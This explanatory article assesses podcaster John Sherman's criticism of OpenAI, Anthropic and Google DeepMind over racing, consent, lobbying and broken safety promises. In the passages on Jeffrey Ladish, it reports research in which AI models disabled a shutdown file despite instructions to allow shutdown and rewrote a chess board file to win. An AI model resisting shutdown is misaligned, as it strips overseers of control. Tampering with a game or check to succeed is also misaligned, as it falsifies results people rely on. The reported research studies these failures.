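# John Sherman's criticism of AI companies and their leaders

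## Who John Sherman is and where he makes his criticism

John Sherman is an American former television journalist who campaigns against the race to build AI more capable than people. Since October 2023 he has hosted *For Humanity*, a podcast about the possibility that AI kills everyone, and he co-hosts *Warning Shots*, a weekly programme on AI news. On both he criticises the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. His main targets are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their chief executives, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. He accuses them of racing recklessly without the public's consent, making safety promises that do not bind them, and ignoring warnings from their own people.

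### From television news to *For Humanity*

Sherman won a Peabody Award for his television work at 29. A friend's November 2023 profile of him at Brockel Press also lists a duPont-Columbia Award, a national Emmy, a national Edward R. Murrow Award and sixteen regional Emmys. These prizes are good evidence that he can find and tell a story, but they have no bearing on whether he is right about machine learning. He left television news to open Storyfarm, a video company, and was its chief executive when he started podcasting.

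In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Sherman read an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had worked on AI safety for more than twenty years. Yudkowsky called for an international halt to large AI training runs and said states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre to enforce it. Sherman told his friend that he was "an optimist to my core and a lover of technology", and that this one article had changed his outlook more than he had thought possible.

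He released a trailer for *For Humanity* on 25 October 2023 and the first full episode, "Please Look Up", five days later. He promised a show for "regular people" that required no technical background. The next two episodes explained why nobody knows how to control advanced AI or can see how it works inside. After a two-part interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and an episode about a public debate, he devoted episode 7 to mothers.

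### The argument and the number

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost everything. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend, and extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Sherman's case for that risk begins with alignment and with interpretability, the effort to understand what happens inside a model. His first episode presented these as the two biggest unsolved problems in AI safety.

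Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, told Sherman about a small alignment failure his team had measured, in a 2026 episode of the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*. The team gave models maths problems to solve on a virtual computer, which then received a notice that it was about to shut down. The models found the file that controlled the shutdown and disabled it so that they could finish. When the team added a plain instruction to allow the shutdown even with tasks remaining, the models still rewrote the file a meaningful share of the time. Ladish did not call this catastrophic. He thought current models did not yet appear to have strong long-term goals, and he reported real progress in interpretability, including ways to detect that a model is considering whether it is being tested. Sherman said in 2023 that the makers of AI have "no idea" how to control it or why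 it does what it does. That was a broadcaster's simplification even then, and the part about why AI does what it does is less accurate now.

A disabled shutdown file does not by itself show that AI would kill everyone. Sherman tried to make the rest of the argument in April 2026, in conversation with Daniel Roher, who directed a documentary about AI. He asked why a system a million times smarter than us would tolerate our control if curiosity is at the core of intelligence. Roher replied that such a system might equally become a benevolent guide, which seems a fair objection. The curiosity argument gives a reason to doubt that people could stay in charge, but no reason to think that losing control would kill them. That missing reason came up a few weeks later on *Warning Shots*, in a comparison taken from a Chinese researcher who had spoken at an event in Washington: humans don't hate ants,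 but they pave over anthills because they have things to build. When Sherman put his case to Elena Schlossberg, who campaigns against data centres in Virginia, she described another way AI could lead to disaster. She did not expect it to become self-aware, but she could imagine people relying on a system whose mistakes, made fast and at scale, set off something irreversible.

People in this field use the term p(doom) for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity. In September 2024 Sherman put his at 75%. By April 2026, when he spoke to Roher, it was 75–80% on a timeline of two to five years, which would mean catastrophe is likely by 2031 at the latest. That is much higher than the estimate in the summary of an earlier interview on his programme, with the New York legislator Alex Bores, which cites researchers who see "up to a 10% chance of extinction".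 The two numbers may not measure quite the same thing, since the summary of the Roher interview applies Sherman's to "catastrophic outcomes", a looser term than extinction. Sherman's estimate isn't based on a calculation, and it barely moved over nineteen months in which AI changed a great deal. Perhaps he had already expected that progress, or perhaps he mostly uses the number to mean "probably, and soon". He also told Roher, somewhat to his own surprise, that he was in the best mental state of his life.

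### Neither journalism nor opinion

From the start Sherman promised that listeners would "meet the heroes and villains", and the show's current description also includes an offer to name them. Through the show's first year he ran a disclaimer, which still appears in the episode list for the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*: "This podcast is not journalism. But it's not opinion either." According to the disclaimer, the show strings together existing facts and underscores the "probable outcome, the end of all life on earth". By October 2024 he had added that the show was a long-form public service announcement.

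Of these labels, "public service announcement" is the accurate one. The maker of a public service announcement settles on the conclusion beforehand and picks facts that support it, even if every statement in it is true. In episode 6, for example, Sherman replayed a 2023 Toronto debate on whether AI threatens human existence. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Sherman named the sides "Team Save Us" and "Team Kill Us". The summary makes clear that the names are his own, but listeners who hear Mitchell, an academic sceptic, introduced as a member of Team Kill Us are told which side is wrong before they hear the arguments.

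Sherman takes part in AI campaigning as well as presenting a show about it. In December 2024 he lobbied congressional staff in Washington alongside the campaign group PauseAI and made an episode about it. In March 2025 he interviewed Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that holds a very large donation, and asked him on air for $10 million to fund media projects that Sherman would direct. Readers should therefore trace his factual claims to whoever first made them and treat his choice of facts and adjectives as advocacy, though his involvement doesn't make the claims false.

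Sherman's most repeated claim, as the show's description puts it, is that the makers of AI openly admit their work could kill all humans, in as soon as two years or, in other versions, two to ten. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But the statement gives no dates, so the timeline needs other support.

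Sherman does let people disagree with him. He gave full interviews to Jad Tarifi, whose company aims for a world with trillions of AGI-enabled robots by 2035, and to the journalist Jacob Ward, who thinks that talking only about extinction alienates the public. Disagreement is also part of the format of *Warning Shots*, the AI Risk Network show he co-hosts with Liron Shapira, who runs the debate channel *Doom Debates*, and Michael Zafiris of the channel Lethal Intelligence. In one 2026 episode, Sherman and Shapira debated AI's effect on wages without reaching agreement. Shapira argued that AI would raise wages, as two centuries of rising productivity had done. Sherman replied that if ninety-five out of a hundred doctors were laid off, the remaining five would have to compete with ninety-five who would work for less.

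Claims also air quickly on a weekly news show. In another episode, Sherman brought up a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran and said he believed AI had helped pick the target. The written summary includes his belief but no evidence for it.

Those summaries are the episode notes posted by the AI Risk Network, which publishes both programmes. They mix the host's words with the guest's and the writer's. The December 2023 notes, for instance, include a complaint that "tech dudes" believe they have "our authorization" to endanger children, but don't attribute it to a speaker. Because Sherman founded the Network, its notes are a reliable source for his argument, though much less so for his exact words.

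### Hired and dismissed by the Center for AI Safety

In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that organised the 2023 extinction statement, made Sherman its Director of Public Engagement and national spokesperson. The announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, said that *For Humanity* had more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers after 18 months and that new podcasts would use humour and "parental instinct" to reach people outside the field. In the same release, Sherman described extinction as "quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered", so the Center must have expected him to speak bluntly.

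He was out of the job within weeks because of an earlier on-air remark, which resurfaced when critics circulated a compilation of clips from his show. Two paraphrases of the remark spread. In one, he predicted that members of the public would try to destroy the AI labs if they understood how large the risk is. In the other, he said that people should burn the labs down and that the employees should go to jail for attempted murder. A compilation is a poor guide to which he meant, because that depends on the surrounding conversation. Even a critic who thought the words came "perilously close" to incitement accepted that he had not directly told anyone to attack lab staff.

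The Center explained itself only briefly, on X, and others argued its case. One argument is that an advocacy group depends on its alliances, and a spokesman whose clips include talk of burning laboratories makes his colleagues' meetings with legislators harder. The stronger argument is that a broadcaster's audience can include people who are unwell or already inclined to violence, and they may take a meaning he didn't intend. A critic who made this argument in November 2025 cited up to six killings by people from the fringes of the AI-safety scene.

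Days later, on 21 November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over fears about Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of the protest group Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence. Kirchner had been Sherman's guest in October 2024, when he said he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longstanding critic of AI "doomers", recounted the episode that December in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. She argues that talk of imminent doom creates the conditions in which vulnerable people radicalise. Kirchner is an awkward example of a listener led astray, because he had blocked the road outside OpenAI before he appeared on Sherman's programme. The case does show that the circles Sherman was addressing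 included people capable of frightening their fellow activists, which is enough to make an employer nervous. Abrams (2026) extends the worry to the mainstream in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, which opens with the trailer for Roher's film.

Sherman's defenders, many of them in the effective altruism movement, thought the Center had fired him out of fear. They said that predicting riots is different from calling for them, and that public fury is a reasonable prediction if the risk is as great as the Center itself says. One cited *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the 1969 Supreme Court decision that lets American law punish advocacy of violence only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Others asked why the Center had hired him at all, when a year and a half of his broadcasts were already online, and feared that firing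 him made the pressure campaign look justified. Shapira has made a similar argument about the article that first alarmed Sherman. After an attack on Altman's property, he debated an engineer who blamed rhetoric like Yudkowsky's, and in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* he rejects the charge completely.

The *Brandenburg* point is correct but doesn't help much, because nobody proposed to prosecute him. The question was whether he should speak for an organisation that needs people who are not yet frightened to listen to it. The Center had a decent case that he shouldn't, though it came late. The complaint about the hiring is harder to answer. Neither side's argument bears on whether his claims about the labs are true.

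Sherman replied in episode 66, in June 2025, near the end of a long interview about AI consciousness. The episode notes, in the feed of the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, list a "Clear Non-Violence Statement" that reads "Violence is never OK. Full stop." A couple of minutes later he announced a newly funded nonprofit for communicating extinction risk, and in the next episode he introduced the AI Risk Network as "five shows, one mission". He also founded a campaign called GuardRailNow. He showed no sign of a lasting feud with his former employer, and that August and September his episode notes still directed listeners to the Center's page for demanding AI safety laws. The following June, the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced a new Head of Public Engagement, Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Meta and the trading company Robinhood.

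When Kirchner disappeared in November 2025, Sherman publicly urged him not to do anything violent, saying violence "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". He also took down the Kirchner interview and a documentary he had made with Stop AI, which had about 60,000 views, but Weiss-Blatt had kept copies of both.

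## The charge that the labs are racing recklessly and without consent

Sherman set out his main argument against the frontier labs over the first seven episodes of *For Humanity*, in late 2023. He argued that the makers of AI say it could kill everyone, yet keep making it more powerful even though they can't reliably control it or see how it works. He also argued that nobody gave them permission to risk other people's lives.

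The catalogue *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity* lists an episode for each step. Episodes two and three cover control and interpretability. The complaint about speed is in the trailer for the first episode: "And yet they keep making it faster and stronger." The point about permission comes from the unattributed December 2023 notes about "tech dudes" that accompanied the episode on mothers.

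Under American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. That standard fits Sherman's charge better than attempted murder, which Kirchner wanted a prosecutor to allege, because nobody thinks the labs intend to kill anyone. The leaders' own statements are strong evidence that they know about the risk, but it is much harder to establish whether they can justify it.

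### What the leaders admit

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 extinction statement. Signing it means accepting that the risk is above zero, which is enough to justify Sherman's use of the word "could". But the statement doesn't estimate how large the risk is, and it calls for mitigation, which every lab says it is already doing.

Altman has gone further when speaking for himself. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he describes the bad case as "lights out for all of us", although he found accidental misuse easier to picture than an AI that decides to be evil. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection by the campaign group ControlAI, reports that he answered "Yes" in October 2025 when asked whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence. Four months earlier he had said OpenAI was above all "a superintelligence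 research company". A campaign group picks the most alarming lines. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) has a more balanced summary of his position, which is that AI will probably be great but people must be careful not to destroy humanity with it.

Amodei, who runs one of the companies in the race, came close to Sherman's charge in January 2026, in a Davos discussion that the World Economic Forum included in its podcast. He thought people could learn to control AI if they worked together, but said there is a "risk of something going wrong" if "we're all racing" too fast for guardrails.

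The timing in Sherman's version has weaker support. In his first notes, in October 2023, he put extinction as soon as "2-10 years" away. He changed this to "2 years" in the notes from November 2023 to October 2024, and the current description is back to two to ten. By the end of October 2026, two years had passed since even the last of the two-year warnings. "As soon as" gives only the earliest date, so the warnings haven't been strictly refuted, but listeners may reasonably discount a date that keeps moving.

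The ten-year version of the claim now has a better source. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has given a personal estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter. He also judged current models to be low-risk. His estimate supports "could kill everyone within ten years" but adds no support for the two-year claim.

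In October 2025 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told Sherman on his show that the chief executive of a major AI company saw a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster as the best hope for a good future, because it might wake the world up in time. Russell is a credible source, but he did not name the executive, and the AI Risk Network worded the remark inconsistently. In the episode's title such an event "might be our only hope", while in the notes it is the executive's "best hope", a weaker claim. The story is good evidence that Russell heard something bleak from someone senior, but it can't support a charge against Altman, Amodei or Hassabis in particular.

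Some critics suspect that executives talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and attracts investors. If they are right, Sherman has mistaken marketing for an admission of danger. That motive may explain some of what chief executives say, but it doesn't explain Hubinger's estimate well, since a safety researcher gains little by telling the public that his employer's industry has a one-in-ten chance of killing them.

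### How large the risk has to be

Sherman's argument works even if the probability is far lower than his own estimate of 75% or more. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. A 10% chance means 800 million. These figures are averages over the possible outcomes. At 1%, everyone dies in one case out of a hundred and nobody dies in the rest. The figures also leave out people not yet born, whom the December 2023 notes include.

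A defender of the labs can do the same arithmetic. Around 60 million people die every year, so an AI that prevented a fifth of those deaths would save 80 million people in under seven years. Axios reported that Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, is as certain of a techno-utopia as the pessimists are of disaster. Sherman is impatient with such optimism. He titled an August 2024 episode "So what exactly is the good case for AI?", and its notes describe the companies' case as "vague, elusive". The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it doesn't show that the benefits are small.

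The point about permission matters most here. Even if large benefits made the gamble a good one, it would still be wrong for a few executives to take it for everybody, just as it would be wrong for a surgeon with excellent odds to operate without the patient's consent.

The argument depends on the risk being real. If it isn't, the labs are imposing only the ordinary hazards of a new product. LeCun and Mitchell denied the risk in the Toronto debate, and so did the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks, in a July 2024 article on why people shouldn't fear AI. Sherman and Shapira went through the article line by line in an episode called "David Brooks: Dead Wrong on AI".

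But even if the sceptics are right about extinction, that doesn't clear Altman, Amodei or Hassabis of recklessness, because they think the danger may be real. A driver who thinks there may be a child behind the car is reckless to reverse without looking, even if the driveway turns out to be empty. Sherman's charge is therefore stronger against executives who worry about extinction than against one who sincerely thinks the danger is a fantasy, although most people would rather have the worried ones running the labs.

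Roher's suggestion that a superintelligence might become a benevolent guide has the same problem. It is a good reason to lower the estimated risk, but someone who thought the benevolent outcome nine times as likely as the fatal one would still be accepting a 10% risk and owe the rest of the world an explanation.

### Control, and the speed of the work

In June 2026, Jeffrey Ladish gave Sherman better support for the premise about control than the slogan that the makers have "no idea". Before the shutdown tests, Ladish's team had models play chess against Stockfish, a much stronger chess engine. Models that could not win fairly found the file that recorded the board position and changed it to give themselves a winning position. Ladish linked this to how companies now train models, by trial and error on tasks that a computer can grade. He said this method had made the models more capable but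 also more willing to lie and cheat.

Ladish also worried about how little of the work people now check. AI agents write hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and nobody, including the engineers at the labs and Ladish himself, reads all of it. According to the AI Risk Network's account, he accepted this for low-stakes jobs, where one AI can check another, but thought it very different for alignment research or the security of critical infrastructure. These specific failures of partial control do support Sherman's conclusion.

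His guests disagree about whether the situation is improving. Bill Foster, a physicist and congressman, came on the show in December 2025 to explain how interpretability is, in the words of the show's notes, "collapsing as models evolve". Ladish reported real progress half a year later. An earlier guest, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, had discussed whether companies could control a model before they had solved alignment. If they can, one step in Sherman's argument fails, because a lab could run a model safely without being sure it is aligned.

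The labs are clearly still making AI stronger. Ladish described engineers who had gone in six months from using AI to help them write code to running twenty agents at a time. Jon Billow, whose firm makes and installs electrical equipment for data centres, raised the show's one serious doubt about how long this can continue. He told Sherman in May 2026 that orders for critical power equipment all go to about five manufacturers, which have long backlogs. By his figures, the United States has roughly 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, a quarter of it for AI, and only about five more gigawatts under active construction. When Sherman asked how long a project promised within a year would really take, Billow said five to seven years.

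Billow thought the delay would give governments time to act. If he is right, Sherman's two-to-five-year timeline looks too short for anything that depends on enormous new data centres. AI progress may not depend on them, since a lab can also build better models by using better methods on the chips it already has.

### What permission would mean

Drivers, airlines and chemical plants all impose risks on strangers without asking each of them. In place of individual consent, legislators set limits, regulators grant licences, and courts award damages. The complaint that the labs lack "our authorization" is therefore too broad if it means that every parent must agree. A better version is that no public body with the power to refuse has ever decided whether anyone should build superintelligence.

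The charge is hard to answer in that form. New York's RAISE Act, whose sponsor, Alex Bores, was on the show in October 2025, covers safety plans and transparency. A company that publishes a safety plan gives the public useful information but doesn't ask for its permission. The popularity of chatbots is also weak evidence of consent. Someone who uses one to write a cover letter has agreed to the terms of service, which can hardly be read as consent to superintelligence.

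Sherman's programme also cites opinion polls. The notes for his autumn 2024 conversation with Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, put public opposition to building superintelligence at 60–80%, without naming the polls. When Sherman spoke to PauseAI volunteers in Brussels in March 2026, the notes put public support for the movement at 80% but said almost nobody was showing up. The low turnout may mean that people who object when polled don't feel strongly or, as the notes for the Roher interview suggest, that they feel powerless. In either case, the polls undermine any claim that the public has quietly agreed.

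Philip Trippenbach, a communications strategist who appeared that same month, gave Sherman a practical reason to put consent first. According to the notes, he argued that "this isn't fair" may be a more powerful message than "we're all going to die". Ladish made the fairness point in June. In the AI Risk Network's paraphrase, he said that a handful of companies are taking an enormous risk on everyone's behalf and that "almost no one signed up for it", wording that closely resembles Sherman's own.

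The fights over data centres show what it looks like when the public can refuse a project. When Amazon Web Services proposed a campus in Prince William County, Virginia, in 2014, Elena Schlossberg's coalition showed that 97% of the power from a planned transmission line would go to Amazon. The coalition lost at first but won after four years. Sherman argued to Ladish that such victories make it harder to believe the public is powerless. They do, but residents can win these fights because a public authority can reject a power line or a building. People who object to the training of a new model have no equivalent authority to appeal to.

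### Why no lab stops first

The labs' best defence is that a careful company that stops leaves AI development to less careful ones. Suppose a lab believes the extinction risk is 10% if it stays in the race and 12% if it drops out. By that estimate, dropping out would add 160 million expected deaths, so staying in is the responsible choice and Sherman is wrong to call it reckless.

This defence has two problems. Every lab can make the same calculation assuming that it is the careful one, and they can't all be right. The calculation also leaves out an agreement to slow down together, which might bring the risk to 5%. A lab that believes its own numbers should publicly push for that agreement. The defence therefore excuses a lab for not stopping alone, but not for never trying to arrange a joint slowdown.

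The same defence is also made at the national level, where the argument is that any American restraint would hand victory to China. Schlossberg dismissed this when she spoke to Sherman in May 2026, saying that Virginia alone has more data centres than China. That is a decent reply to someone who wants another data centre in her county, but it doesn't address what Chinese developers would do if American labs paused. Any joint slowdown would have to deal with that question.

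Ladish, who used to work at Anthropic, also disagrees with how Sherman portrays the people involved. He was careful not to describe the labs' staff as reckless or evil. Many of them, he said, care about getting this right, but they work inside companies that reward speed and capability, and their private worries don't change that. These incentives explain the race better than bad character does, because the incentive explanation predicts that replacing the people would change little. It fits badly with a programme that promises heroes and villains, and with Sherman's complaint, in the Roher interview, about the "fake earnestness" of AI chief executives. However, it excuses an engineer more than a chief executive, because Altman and Amodei have a large say in what their companies reward.

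When Sherman discusses remedies, he sounds much closer to Ladish. In January 2026 he interviewed Peter Sparber, who once helped the tobacco industry fight off regulation. Sparber argued that the way to get safe AI is to make unsafe AI bad for business, through liability and pressure from investors. By March the notes from Brussels described this outcome as the "winning state", alongside Sherman's view that laws and treaties alone won't save us. Sherman would not need this plan if he thought the problem was a few bad men.

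### Asking the labs to slow down

In September 2025 Sherman interviewed two hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. The AI Risk Network identifies them only as Michael and Dennis, and says that a protester called Guido had inspired them with a strike in San Francisco. The notes describe their aim both as a pause in frontier AI development and as a public commitment from leaders such as Hassabis to slow the race. The commitment would have been much easier to grant, because Hassabis could have said that he would slow down if his competitors did, without giving them any advantage.

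He did back a slowdown a year later, when a competitor proposed one. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him.

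With those endorsements, the heads of all three labs had accepted that the race was too fast, which is much of what Sherman had been saying since 2023. They had also made it harder to argue that the others would never agree. The employees' letter partly answers the objection about consent, because in it they took the matter to an elected government. None of this amounts to the pause that the hunger strikers wanted, and Amodei opposes a general one. Ladish had spoken to Sherman before any of these calls, when Anthropic and OpenAI had only suggested being able to slow down if AI began to improve itself too quickly. Ladish said that it was easy to say such things, but that it was worth holding the labs to them.

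## The charge that the leaders' safety promises do not bind them

Ladish advises holding the labs to their words but doesn't say what could make them keep their promises. Sherman's programmes give three reasons to expect that nothing will, and tend not to separate them: the leaders don't mean what they say, their companies lobby in private against the rules they ask for in public, and companies break even sincere promises once keeping them costs money.

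The claims that leaders are insincere, that they lobby, and that their promises do not bind them need different evidence. Evidence of insincerity would be private documents or testimony from colleagues that contradicts a leader's public statements. Evidence of lobbying includes letters, disclosure forms and donations. Testing whether a promise binds requires looking at what the company did when keeping it was against the company's interests. A sincere chief executive who never hired a lobbyist could still fail that test.

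### Whether they mean it

Sherman made his remark about "fake earnestness" in his April 2026 conversation with Roher, who had interviewed Altman and other AI chief executives for his film. According to the AI Risk Network, Roher found "no interior life" to reach in them, only layers of polished talking points. His session with Altman frustrated both men, which Roher blamed on an "energetic misalignment". Sherman added the accusation that the earnestness was fake and shielded a deeper evasion.

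Executives rehearse for a feature documentary whether or not they are honest, so polish is weak evidence either way. People are also poor judges of sincerity. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 studies and found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Roher's own experience is another reason for caution. He found Yudkowsky convincing, but also Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who expects AI to bring abundance, and they can't both be right.

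OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. That is better evidence than an interviewer's sense of him, because it came from colleagues who had watched him for years. But the board gave few details, he was back within a week, and a law firm later concluded after a review that his conduct had not required his removal.

The suspicion fits Amodei less well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he had his own company to promote. Sincerity also matters less than Sherman's remark implies, because competition can prevent a sincere leader from keeping his promises, and the law can bind leaders whether or not they are sincere.

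### What the companies lobby for

Roher and Sherman also said that the industry asks for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. This charge is too broad, because the three labs have behaved differently.

The charge fits OpenAI best. In May 2023 Altman asked the United States Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. The next month *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials for a lighter AI Act, as Sherman's programme alleges.

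OpenAI's later opposition was mostly public. In August 2024 it wrote against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from large models, which the governor vetoed. Its successor, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A month before the legislature passed SB 53, OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to European or federal rules.

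OpenAI published its own regulatory plan in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of the plan by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that OpenAI had specified preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, far more fully than the methods for measuring risk, the danger thresholds or the bodies that would carry out the assessments. The part of the plan that would remove existing rules was close to ready, but most of what would replace them did not yet exist.

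Sherman's programmes contain one good example of concealment. In April 2026 the hosts of *Warning Shots* discussed the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which looked like a grassroots child-safety group. The AI Risk Network said that OpenAI was behind it and that it was pressing California parents' groups to weaken the protections they wanted. Sherman described the method as building a weaker copy of your enemy and then dealing with the copy as if it were genuine. The dispute was not about extinction, but it is a reason to ask who funds similar coalitions in future.

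Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 before the legislature voted. Its cofounder Jack Clark criticised an early version of New York's RAISE Act as too broad, but the company supported the law that the governor eventually signed. Amodei campaigned openly against a 2025 attempt to preempt state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that a federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

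A better complaint against Anthropic is that it asked for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that Amodei wanted to start with transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act and add binding rules later, even though he expected powerful AI within one or two years. By June 2026 he had conceded that transparency laws, export controls and data collection were "not enough", and said they had felt like all that was possible.

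Hypocrisy is harder to prove in Google's case because the company asked for less regulation in the first place. It opposed SB 1047, and in March 2025 it urged the White House to support preemption of state laws on frontier AI. Trade groups it belongs to opposed SB 53. Google did most of this lobbying against regulation under its own name or through well-known associations.

Alex Bores was the obvious guest to ask about lobbying, since he had sponsored the RAISE Act. The notes for his October 2025 interview mention the political difficulty of passing such laws but contain no accusation against any lab. The bill the legislature passed that June would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December dropped that ban and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.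 The changes alone can't show which company influenced her.

The election money is easier to trace. In November 2025 Bores, who was running for Congress, became the first declared target of Leading the Future, a political fund whose main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman gave his own money, so OpenAI can say it spent nothing. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours AI regulation, and an affiliate of that group then spent money supporting Bores. Money tied to AI labs was therefore on both sides of the same congressional race, which complicates any account of what "the labs" want as a group.

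### When a promise becomes expensive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it added a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns and promised that anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. By 2025 investors wanted ordinary shares, and OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would provide them.

On 4 August 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, published an open letter about the plan. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the actor Stephen Fry. Tyler Johnston, who runs the group, explained the letter to Sherman in episode 68. The complaint, as the AI Risk Network quotes it, was that OpenAI was "making a deal on humanity's behalf without allowing us to see the contract".

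The signatories asked OpenAI seven questions:

- Would it keep a legal duty to put its charitable mission ahead of profit?
- Would the nonprofit keep full control of the company?
- Which of the nonprofit's directors would receive shares?
- Would the caps on profit survive?
- Did OpenAI plan to sell AGI commercially, despite its promise to keep AGI under nonprofit control?
- Would it reaffirm its charter, including the pledge to stop competing and start helping if another responsible developer came close to AGI first?
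- Would it release the operating agreement that set out its existing obligations?

OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, on terms it had negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors, although at first nearly the same people sat on both boards. The restructuring removed the profit caps. The duty to the mission survived in part. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, but on other matters they can also weigh shareholders' financial interests. The terms did not make the pledge to stop competing legally binding.

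Sherman can fairly cite the caps as a promise that was kept only until it became expensive. But the rule about safety decisions is one of the few safety commitments at any lab that an outside official can enforce. Two attorneys general secured it by using the say that charity law gave them in the restructuring.

Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February 2026 is a clearer example. Since 2023, the company had promised not to train more dangerous models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. The new policy commits it to delay only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody while its competitors continued. That may be true, but it also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* includes the weakened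 pledge and the company's filing to sell shares to the public in the same timeline.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the lab employees' letter, also states that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. On *Warning Shots* in May 2026, Zafiris argued that Anthropic's valuation of almost a trillion dollars would push it to release products faster and leave safety until after the next milestone.

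Labs do sometimes give up sales for the sake of safety. That spring Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because the model was so good at finding security holes, and let only about forty large companies use it. Some people on Discord, a chat service, then guessed the web address from the names of earlier models and used Mythos for weeks, as the *Warning Shots* hosts recounted in late April. Shapira concluded that the industry's infrastructure doesn't match its assurances. This failing differs from the one Sherman alleges, because Anthropic had meant to keep its word.

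### The tobacco comparison and the business remedy

Peter Sparber was once a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' lobby. The *Chicago Tribune* reported in 2012 that he had cultivated state fire marshals, who then campaigned for flame-retardant furniture rather than self-extinguishing cigarettes. He told Sherman that AI companies were using the same tactics. According to the episode notes, he argued that AI doesn't need to outsmart humanity to beat regulation, because money, time and political cover are enough. An industry can delay enforcement and win over its regulators without breaking any law.

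Parts of the tobacco comparison fit well. OpenAI's child-safety coalition closely resembles the fire marshals, and Zafiris himself brought up tobacco when the hosts discussed the coalition. Cigarette companies also pressed state legislatures to override stricter local smoking rules, much as OpenAI and Google have asked Washington to override the states. The comparison is weaker on candour, because Altman and Amodei volunteered that their product might kill people, while cigarette makers spent decades denying that theirs did.

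Because Sparber distrusted lawmakers, he favored making unsafe AI bad for business through liability and pressure from investors, a remedy Sherman took up from him. Sparber also thought third-party standards might matter more than legislation.

Giving up on law and relying on liability is difficult because liability is itself a form of law. Judges apply it under rules that legislators can weaken, so the lobbyists Sparber described would try to weaken those rules instead. Liability also applies only after harm has occurred. A company that fears a billion-dollar verdict will take more care to avoid accidents that leave someone alive to sue, but nobody could sue after human extinction. Mowshowitz wants AI companies to remain fully liable, but he doubts that liability is enough on its own because of a related problem, misaligned incentives.

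The remedy can still help indirectly if the carelessness that causes a small accident also raises the risk of a large one. Insurers and investors might then demand the kind of outside standards Sparber had in mind. This link between small and large accidents seems plausible for weak security or a model that deletes a customer's files, but less so for a model that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to.

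### The promises of November 2026

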